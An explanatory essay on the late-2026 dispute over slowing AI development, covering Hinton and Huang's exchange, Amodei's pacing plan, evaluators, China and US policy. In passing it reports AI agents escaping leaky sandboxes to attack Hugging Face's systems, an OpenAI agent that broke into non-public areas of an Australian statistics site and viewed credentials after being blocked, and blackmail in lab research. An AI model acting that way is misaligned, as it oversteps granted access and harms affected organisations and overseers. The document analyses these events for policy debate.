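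People's estimates of a probability can depend on the format in which they give them. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public about the chance of human extinction. The typical reply was several per cent when they answered in percentages, but less than one in a million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. Most people have no practice in telling one chance in a hundred from one in a million, and "1 per cent" may be the smallest number that comes naturally to them. The AI researchers also answered in percentages, so some who said 5 per cent may have meant little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

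### Whether the numbers can guide policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that problems like these make the estimates unfit to guide policy. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to other people by pointing to similar past cases or to a well-tested theory of how the event happens, as astronomers can with asteroid strikes. They argued that forecasts of human extinction caused by AI have neither and so rest on personal judgement, and that nobody has a track record of judging events of this kind. They also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them better reasons than someone's intuition, even an eminent person's. They preferred policies that make sense whatever the odds turn out to be.

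This is a good argument against writing "10 per cent" into a law, but a weaker one for carrying on as before. A government that does nothing is also judging that the risk is too small to justify acting, and it has no base rate for that judgement either. Governments also have to prepare for wars and new diseases without reliable probabilities, and often they need only a rough idea of whether a risk is large enough to matter.

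Their preference for policies that make sense under any estimate helps sort Amodei's proposals. Embedded evaluators cost fairly little and would be useful even to someone who thinks extinction is impossible, because they might catch another attack like the Hugging Face one. Slowing down costs much more, so whether it is worthwhile depends more on the odds.

This illustration uses invented inputs and is not an estimate. C is the harm from slowing down, including the delay to medicines and income. L is the loss if disaster happens, and p is the probability that it does. Slowing down reduces that probability by some fraction f, so on average it prevents a loss of p × f × L. Slowing down is worthwhile if this is more than C, or equivalently if L/C is greater than 1/(p × f).

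Suppose that f is 10 per cent, so that slowing down removes a tenth of the risk.

| Probability of disaster (p) | Risk removed (p × f) | Slowing pays if disaster would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 times as much as slowing |
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 100 times as much as slowing |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | 20 times as much as slowing |

If slowing down costs 1 per cent of a year's world output, these ratios mean that it is worth doing at a p of 10 per cent when disaster would cost more than one year's output. At 1 per cent, disaster would have to cost more than ten years' output. Human extinction would cost far more than either, because it would end all production permanently. Someone who accepts these inputs should therefore favour slowing down whether the probability is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. A disaster that cost five years' output would justify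 slowing down at 10 per cent but not at 1 per cent. The botnet that Amodei feared would not justify a slowdown this expensive at any probability, because hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is less than 1 per cent of a year's world output.

The calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly the uncertainty in f. Nobody has measured how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, so f is at least as much of a guess as p. If f is only 1 per cent, every threshold in the table becomes ten times higher. The value of f could even be negative, because the risk would rise if careful companies slowed down and reckless ones overtook them, or if democracies slowed down and lost the lead to a government that cares less about safety. If p is 10 per cent and f is minus 10 per cent, slowing down would raise the chance of disaster to 11 per cent.

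When the possible loss is as large as extinction, the calculation therefore depends much more on whether f is positive than on the exact value of p. Hinton can support a slowdown without knowing the odds, but he needs some reason to think it would help. The calculation also compares slowing down only with doing nothing, when a less drastic measure might remove just as much risk. And with a large enough L, it would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the odds, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

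### Huang's attack, September 2026

Huang made his case in two interviews. CBS broadcast the first on Sunday 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he said, adding that there was zero chance it would be. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that Huang called the predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and thought the people making them must have hidden motives. Huang accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate but regarded safety mainly as an engineering problem, and said companies should put engineers to work on it and stop scaring people.

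Huang's estimate of zero was for a specific date. CBS News likewise reported, in its summary of *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, that he rejected predictions that AI could destroy humanity in a few years. Hinton's usual figure covers about 30 years, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other. A person could believe both that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone by 2030 and that there is a 10 per cent chance it will by 2056. Huang was closer to contradicting Paul Christiano, who Field reported had said in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

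Huang discussed Hinton by name in the second interview, with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, published on 23 September. According to Scribner, Klein asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Other accounts attach the same figure to different outcomes. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" or on research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He called such predictions hurtful and said they might put young people off going to college by making them think there would be no jobs for them.

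Huang also attacked Hinton's record. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "All of his predictions have been wrong." His example was Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than they were at reading scans within five years. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, and Huang thinks the forecast was badly wrong and did harm.

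According to 凤凰网's summary, Huang said AI can now analyse medical images better than people can, but a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and look after patients. Faster reading let hospitals handle more cases, he said, so they needed more doctors. If so, Hinton was right that AI would learn to read scans, though he expected it too soon, and wrong about how this would affect the profession. That mistake is a reason for caution about his predictions of how society will respond to AI. It is weaker evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent system, since that depends mainly on what the technology can do.

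Hinton's predictions haven't all been wrong, either. In 2023 he correctly predicted that nobody would pause AI development. He gave up his old forecast that AI would take 30 to 50 years to become more intelligent than people because he had underestimated AI.

Huang told Klein that labs unable to control their models should not release them, and he backed outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). If the labs insist that nobody can control their products, he said, then "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). He may have meant this as a challenge to company leaders whose warnings he didn't believe. Taken literally, his statement is stricter than anything Amodei had asked for, and rather close to Hinton's view that it would be foolish to build AI more intelligent than people before working out how to control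 it.

The remaining difference is that Hinton's rule would apply before a company trained a system, while a rule against shipping unsafe products would not cover models that a company does not release.

### Hinton's answers, October and November 2026

Hinton replied in an interview that the Guardian published on 13 October. Constantin reports that Hinton denied making a specific forecast and said he wanted to show that the danger was serious. He said people would refuse to board a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. In 凤凰网's longer account, he also said that we don't know how serious the risk is, only that it is serious.

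Hinton says he is guessing, but the comparison works because it doesn't depend on the disputed 10 per cent figure. Hardly anyone would board a bus with a 1 per cent chance of crashing either, so the conclusion holds across nearly the whole of his range from 1 to 99 per cent.

The bus analogy works less well in other ways. A passenger who skips the bus loses very little because they can take the next one, but forgoing or delaying AI means that some people wait longer for treatments they need. The bus also stops if nobody gets on, whereas Hinton has said for years that AI will keep going whatever any one country decides. Finally, passengers can choose for themselves, while most people have had no say in how quickly companies develop AI. That last difference arguably strengthens Hinton's case, since it seems worse to impose a risk on other people than to accept it oneself.

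He also answered the charge about his record, at least indirectly. He said that a few years ago people dismissed as science fiction the idea of AI agents that go rogue and learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened". The Guardian presented this remark alongside the Hugging Face attack, which agents coordinated without being asked, though they were trying to pass a test and people were able to stop them. The attack shows that critics were too quick to call such behaviour fantasy, but it doesn't show how likely that behaviour is to end in extinction.

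He said he worried most that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". This argument is about the size of the loss (L) rather than its probability (p). Hospitals could recover from a bad forecast about radiologists by training more of them, but nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control, so precautions against it make sense at much lower odds than for a correctable mistake.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Huang had resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and board member on 12 November, with immediate effect. Hinton was therefore answering a former chief executive when he returned to the subject late that month, although 凤凰网 still gave Huang his old title on 1 December. Hinton said that researchers who believe AI may threaten human survival and keep quiet about it are the ones behaving irresponsibly, and that fear of alarming the public is no reason to avoid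 the subject.

### Which points each man answered

Huang was right that Hinton's figure of 10 per cent is not scientific. No experiment or tested theory produces it, and Hinton had himself called it a wild guess on CNN the month before Huang's interviews. But Hinton keeps using the number to convey how serious the risk is, and a percentage from a Nobel laureate sounds more like a finding than he says it is. On Australian radio he was content with "more than 1 per cent and less than 99", which is more honest about what he knows.

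If the odds are unknown, though, nobody can be sure they are zero. Huang had no more research behind his figure than Hinton had behind his. He was talking only about the end of the world by 2030, and a very small number is reasonable for so short a period. Exactly zero is harder to defend, because no evidence could ever change it. If an AI system did something three times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one, someone who began at 10 per cent should move to 25 per cent under the standard rule for updating probabilities, and someone who began at 1 per cent should move to about 3. Someone who began at zero would stay there. Huang probably didn't mean zero so literally, any more than Hinton means 10 per cent to be exact.

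Hinton's reply about silence addresses only part of the complaint that his predictions do harm. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks researchers should keep their fears to themselves. A doctor who suspects a serious illness should say so, even if the news is frightening. But Huang worried more specifically that warnings discourage young people from studying, and Hinton does not address this in the published accounts of his October and November remarks. Huang did not support this claim with any research, so it was as much a guess as the prediction he was criticising. A student might skip college because of a forecast about jobs, as with radiology, but it is less obvious why a 10 per cent chance of extinction would lead them to do so.

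Huang accused AI leaders in general of hidden motives. The accusation fits Hinton poorly, because he left Google in 2023 and has no frontier company to promote. It fits Amodei better, since a slowdown could protect Anthropic's position. But Huang had at least as strong a financial reason to play down the danger, because Nvidia makes its money selling the chips that fast development requires. Someone's motives are a reason to check their argument more carefully, but both sides' arguments here could be checked without considering motives.

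Huang did not really answer Hinton's point that there would be no second chance. His radiology example, his complaint about science and his estimate of zero per cent all concern how likely disaster is, not what people should do about a small chance of something they could not undo. Hinton argued that the risk is serious but did not show that slowing AI development would reduce it.

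## Arguments for and against slowing down, September to November 2026

One of the main disputes of the autumn was whether a slowdown would make anyone safer. By the time Hinton spoke on Australian radio, leaders of three rival companies had backed Amodei. Their critics included both people who thought the danger was science fiction and people who thought a slowdown did not go nearly far enough.

### Who else backed the call

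The endorsements came within nine hours. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). About an hour later, Elon Musk wrote on X that "Dario is right". Musk heads SpaceX, whose AI division used to be called xAI. Berkowitz found the support surprising because Musk had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 pause letter a few months before launching xAI.

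Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at 12.30 p.m., agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and saying this had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Times of Oman's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace* (2026). He had been leaning towards this view since the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported that he said on a podcast in July that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that Amodei's direction was correct but the details needed working through.

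None of the supporters named a limit on how fast their models should improve. Altman's only firm promise was to let in outside evaluators, and Musk made no commitment in his three-word statement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join the supporters that day. In July he had told The New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web.

### Anthropic's motives

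In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei believes what he writes but "is not worried enough to delay going public". He objects that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

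EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, reprinted from The Conversation, explains how a slowdown might benefit the big AI companies, partly by delaying stricter laws. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The big companies would also have time to recoup their spending on existing models, and a respectable excuse if progress was about to stall anyway.

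The last suggestion fits the evidence badly, since METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The others are plausible, and could be true without anyone lying, because people find it easy to believe in a policy that also suits them.

Support from Anthropic's rivals counts against the idea that pacing is a trick to protect Anthropic from OpenAI, but not against the idea that it protects the big American companies from everyone else. If a slowdown would freeze the companies in their current order, Altman and Musk were agreeing to stay behind. They may have hoped that a slower leader would be easier to catch, or cared more about keeping smaller companies out. Altman did give up, or at least postpone, a public offering. Berkowitz reports that Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

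The July letter from AI employees is harder to explain as one company's strategy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that agreement among staff from such bitter rivals was striking.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had made the same point about the July letter: "They could just stop." The dare has some value as a test of sincerity because slowing down, unlike writing an essay, costs a company money. But Anthropic's leaders could sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first if they believe that slowing down alone would only put a less careful company in front.

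Hinton's support helps here up to a point. He has no job at an AI company, and he had warned against building superintelligence before Amodei's essay came out. He may have a financial interest, because he sold a company to Google in 2013 and worked there for ten years, so he could own shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Wood does not mention his investments. Even if he owns shares, they seem unlikely to be the reason for warnings he has repeated since 2023, often while criticising the companies.

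His support therefore makes it less likely that the warning is a sales pitch. It is a much weaker reply to Karpf, who accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to his remedy.

### Who should set the speed

Even a company with good motives may be the wrong one to decide how fast it should develop AI. Karpf thinks Amodei's basic mistake is to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do much more to enforce rules and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

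Karpf's most concrete worry is that evaluators who work inside the companies won't stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator with the same skills earns $80,000 and sits among Anthropic's staff looking at the same data, Karpf expects them to apply for a job there eventually. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason not to annoy the company. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

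The comparison is only partly fair. Enron paid Andersen, but METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic. METR also published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. The worry about jobs is harder to dismiss, because the pay gap and the small number of people with the right skills would remain even if the evaluators were scrupulous. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

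EconoTimes compares two historical cases. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists working on the new DNA technologies did much to keep research from outpacing what they knew about its safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. The article argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. AI companies are much more like Boeing in this respect.

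In Amodei's defence, he wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and to give legal support for any agreement between companies. Companies can also act in weeks, while a new law may take years. B. Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, divides the work in a way both sides might accept. He told Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, that governments can set legal limits and make clear who is liable, but the companies have to develop the technology that enforces those limits.

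This objection is about who should control a slowdown, so a person can accept it and still want a slowdown. Barack Obama and Kamala Harris were demanding public oversight by mid-September, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). Hinton is closer to Karpf than to Amodei on this point, since he has said he likes the idea of a regulator that could keep an unsafe model off the market.

### China

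Four days before Amodei's essay, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a slowdown, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", and added that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown for the same reason.

Amodei agrees with Bessent about the danger. He writes that American companies' lead over authoritarian countries will limit how far democracies can slow down, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than that lead. The extra year or two he hopes to gain may therefore be more than democracies can take without China's cooperation.

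Selling China fewer chips is one way to slow it down, and Amodei's plan, according to EconoTimes, includes strict limits on chip exports to countries that don't agree to put safety first. But Beijing already sees the call for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China calls it a "Cold War tactic". Tighter chip limits would strengthen that suspicion. They might give the democracies more time but make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Amodei also wants.

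Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Turning a better model into drones also requires mining minerals, building factories and training engineers. He also cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources count them differently.

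Amodei says that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard says this argument is missing a step, because a slightly better benchmark score would not give China that power. If small leads matter little, losing one for a few months would do less harm than Amodei fears, and democracies could safely slow down more than he allows. Bauschard does say that a specific gap could be decisive, for example if one side had a system for cyberattacks that the other could not detect or recover from.

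Recursive self-improvement, Amodei's reason for slowing down, is also a reason to fear falling behind. If AI speeds up AI development, the first company to benefit may pull further ahead each month, and a six-month lead could grow until nobody can catch up.

Bauschard also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI might escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. That seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects will face the alignment risks too, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate militarily.

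Bauschard's warning about conflict is stronger. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to an overwhelming advantage, they might act first, by moving against Taiwan or trying to sabotage American AI projects. He takes this scenario from a March 2025 report by FP Analytics. A large American lead could therefore be dangerous even if the United States never misused it. A slower race would give each side less reason to panic, as long as both could see that it had slowed.

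### Whether anyone can slow AI down

In October the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*. The article calls a slowdown very unlikely because the Chinese government and Trump have both dismissed the idea, and notes that Europe's technology industry has little interest in it. It argues that governments should instead get better at detecting AI incidents and telling the people who need to respond.

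The article's main example is an internal OpenAI test in June 2026, in which an agent was looking for figures on public spending on skin-disease medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When a government statistics site blocked it, the agent got into non-public areas, ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved some files. OpenAI waited three months to tell the Australian government and then wrote to an agency's general inbox, where the email went unopened for five days. The site held statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told a parliamentary committee that the company should have notified the authorities immediately.

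Better incident reporting would have fixed an obvious failure in this case, and it doesn't require an agreement with China. It would also help people who want a slowdown, since they need to know how often AI agents misbehave. Governments do not have to choose between better reporting and a slowdown, because Amodei's evaluators would report incidents as part of their job.

Reporting works best when people can repair the damage. Australia could investigate, change its passwords and fix its website. If the agents had been capable enough to take over the internet, or to stop anyone from switching them off, a prompt report would have helped much less. Reports of small failures might still prevent a large one if companies learn from them quickly enough, but faster progress leaves less time for that.

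Even some people who would like a global agreement share the article's pessimism about one. New Zealand's Science Media Centre asked academics about the call, and *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) published their answers. Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, said that he would "love to see" a global agreement but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He said the Montreal Protocol succeeded in protecting the ozone layer because there was a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and the cost of switching was much lower. The Paris Agreement on climate change has missed its aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. AI looks more like climate change, because countries have no obvious substitute for it and giving it up would be expensive. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing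 the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

Smaller slowdowns are possible, however. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its own model training for a time, though no treaty or law required it. This shows that one company can slow down and survive, but not that all the big companies could slow down together for two years. Lensen also opposed giving up, and wanted New Zealand to work with other middle-sized countries and set up its own AI institute.

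### Whether the danger is real

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told Fortune that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

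He blames the Hugging Face attack on poor engineering. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He considers the attack entirely preventable and thinks the right response is to build better sandboxes.

He is right that the sandboxes failed, and an OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint about the labs' security that week. But the agents did what OpenAI asked only in a narrow sense, since nobody had asked them to attack another company. Hinton's argument about sub-goals predicts this kind of gap between what people ask for and what a system does to achieve it. Better sandboxes would make the gap less dangerous but would not eliminate it.

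LeCun gave more technical reasons in Seoul on 12 October, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He said today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He said it relies on what it learned in training and does not understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next. He argued that AI improves gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over. He also said developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft if proper safety standards were in place.

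Mathematics and software are a large exception, because LeCun agrees that AI does more there than repeat what it has learned. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down both involve software, since hacking is a software skill and so is much of the work of building the next AI model. A system that knows little about the physical world could still attack a bank or a power grid through its computers.

His point about gradual progress is more helpful to Amodei's critics, since small steps give companies more chances to notice a problem. But a model could improve in small steps and still go from harmless to dangerous in a year if the steps come quickly enough, and Amodei wants to lengthen the time between them.

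LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and said that many people in AI safety have an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, notes that Amodei has denied being a follower. LeCun also has a commercial interest, because his company benefits if investors believe that today's language models are limited. The company, AMI Labs, builds *world models*, systems meant to learn how the physical world works, and in June he was raising $1 billion for it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. Commercial interest is no better an argument against LeCun than against Amodei, but anyone who discounts one man's view because of it should also discount the other's.

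Ravindran said there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", because people would have to make a long series of decisions before an AI system could do anything in the real world. Someone would have to connect it to the power grid, let it control a laboratory or give it money to spend, and people could refuse at each step.

This is more reassuring if the decisions are independent. Suppose a disaster requires five bad decisions, and people have a 50 per cent chance of getting each one wrong. If the decisions are unrelated, the chance of getting all five wrong is about 3 per cent. If the same competitive pressure drives all of them, a society that makes the first mistake will probably make the others too, and the chance could be close to 50 per cent. The incidents of 2026 also show that agents can act without people making some of these decisions. OpenAI's agents got access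 to Hugging Face's systems although nobody at OpenAI had decided to give it to them.

The statistician and machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan is harsher than Ravindran about the people who worry. In an interview with Libération, available in English in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He did not mind people discussing it, but thought that making it the dominant topic was very harmful. He described many of the worried staff at AI companies as naive 25-year-olds, often from the humanities, who have never built real products for real people.

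That may describe some of them, but not Hinton, who is in his late seventies and helped invent the technology, or Bengio. Their arguments could also be right even if many of the people repeating them were young and naive. Lensen took a position between the two camps. He thought people should be somewhat sceptical of technology bosses who might be promoting fear for marketing or to keep out competitors, but he also wanted New Zealand to prepare for AI's harms, including existential ones.

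### The case for a halt

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a law to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Hinton's rule about superintelligence also goes further than slowing development.

Amodei's essay contains a good argument for a halt, though he doesn't use it as one. If current models are the gold mine he describes, researchers could study them for a long time before needing anything more capable. Some problems may appear only in stronger models, but that is a reason to build those models eventually, after researchers have learned more from current ones.

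Anthropic had already argued against pausing alone. On 3 November, Geoffrey Irving replied to a similar argument by the writer Scott Alexander in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). Irving proposes that one frontier company announce that it has stopped research to make its models more capable. The company would choose its own definition of the pause, which is much easier than negotiating one with everyone else, and move its staff to alignment and to improving products. If no other company followed, it would start training again.

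The condition changes the companies' prisoner's dilemma. Stopping first would always be a losing move if each company could choose only once, but they choose again every month. A company that stops for two months finds out whether its rivals meant what they said on 12 September, and loses roughly two months of progress if nobody joins it. If they do join, it gets a pause without a treaty. The company also meets the challenge from Sacks and Sinofsky.

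But two months may be too short for rivals to respond, and a long pause would cost more. The company would also have to judge whether a rival had really stopped or had only said so. Irving accepts that such evidence is ambiguous. He thinks this is a problem for Alexander's side too, because a company that promises to pause only under certain conditions has to decide whether those conditions exist, and companies rarely act on evidence this uncertain.

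Many of the insiders who wanted the option of slowing down did not want a halt. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that he had talked to many of the July letter's signatories and that "they don't want a pause". A proposal for a halt might therefore have lost some of the support that made pacing look politically possible.

### How much Hinton's support should count

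Hinton has worked on neural networks for about fifty years, so his opinion deserves weight on whether they could become more intelligent than people and pursue their own goals. He knows less than the companies about their latest models, since he left Google in 2023. He has no special expertise on whether China would also slow down or who should regulate the companies.

Hinton's support was also predictable, which makes it weaker evidence for Amodei's warning than support from a likely opponent would be. To use invented figures, suppose that someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the warning is sound. If Hinton would back a sound warning 95 per cent of the time and an unsound one 70 per cent of the time, his support should raise that person's estimate to about 58 per cent. If LeCun had backed the warning instead, and would do so for 30 per cent of sound warnings and only 2 per cent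 of unsound ones, the estimate should rise to about 94 per cent.

Hinton's endorsement was not entirely independent of Anthropic either, because the blackmail example he gave on the radio came from the company's own research. For anyone who suspects Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents is better evidence than Hinton's opinion.

Hinton's endorsement gave people a reason to take Amodei's warning seriously without having to trust a company that was about to sell shares. People who had dismissed the warning as marketing had to explain why a retired scientist with no AI company was saying much the same thing. He probably also brought it to people who would never read a long essay by a chief executive.

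Prizes can't settle the scientific disagreement, because LeCun and Hinton shared one for the same body of work. Better evidence might settle part of it. LeCun's explanation of the 2026 incidents will look right if companies build well-designed sandboxes and more capable agents stop getting out of them, while Hinton's will look right if the agents keep getting out. Neither result would show how much risk is worth accepting to get new medicines a year or two sooner, and a Nobel laureate's opinion on that question should count no more than anyone else's.

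## What companies, governments and Hinton did next, to December 2026

By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both brought in outside evaluators, and Anthropic had put off training its next model. The leading companies still had no shared limit on the pace of development. President Trump, who had earlier called the danger a hoax, had said he didn't mind guardrails, but Congress had passed no law to slow AI down.

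### The evaluators arrive

Amodei had promised in September to let evaluators into Anthropic regardless of what its competitors did. Within a week, on 18 September, the company named the first ones when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and speak directly to employees. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work.

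Anthropic pays Accenture, an arrangement close to the one Karpf had warned about when he brought up Enron's auditors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the company had said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the things an evaluator needs and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture is not obviously independent if Anthropic pays it, but it is big enough to survive losing one client, which a small nonprofit might not be.

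METR is the better example of what Amodei had promised. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices, and internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can redact certain categories of sensitive information and decides what falls within them.

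Three weeks later METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the company's August risk report, which covered the dangers of AI doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the capability level at which the company is supposed to start worrying more. Anthropic let METR publish this, which counts in favour of the arrangement. An outsider with only the public version of the report would also have struggled to reach such a finding.

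Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, argued on the day of Anthropic's announcement that access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. According to EconoTimes, she said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require a copy of the model. She added that an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and that better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the model alone could therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

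OpenAI moved more slowly and promised less, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR, the safety lab Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the choices but argued that the programme fell short of Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later, weaker promise to the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. He hoped that OpenAI would build on this first phase to meet the full commitment.

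### Washington's response

The promise to the White House was a change, because Trump had at first rejected the whole subject. On 14 September, the day Wood reported Hinton's radio interview, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

EconoTimes reported that members of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face on 15 September for a briefing on incidents in which companies had lost control of AI agents. The closed Senate briefing where Hinton heard frontier AI compared to new medicines took place around the same time.

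The White House then took several steps that matched parts of Amodei's plan, though it did not adopt the plan itself. It moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

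A hotline might be useful because, if a swarm of agents began attacking computers around the world, each government would need to know quickly whether the other had launched it. A hotline also requires much less of both countries than a limit on AI progress, since neither has to let inspectors in. The accord supports the first step of Amodei's plan but leaves out the second, because a company can admit evaluators and still improve its models as fast as it likes.

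Trump's position remained unclear. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These remarks are compatible if he wants companies to accept guardrails voluntarily, but they offer little encouragement to anyone who wants a law.

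The midterm elections made a law somewhat more likely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats would take control of the House and Senate in January and their leaders had joined calls for a bill. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any law passed before 2029 probably needs either his agreement or many Republican votes.

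### Anthropic's draft bill

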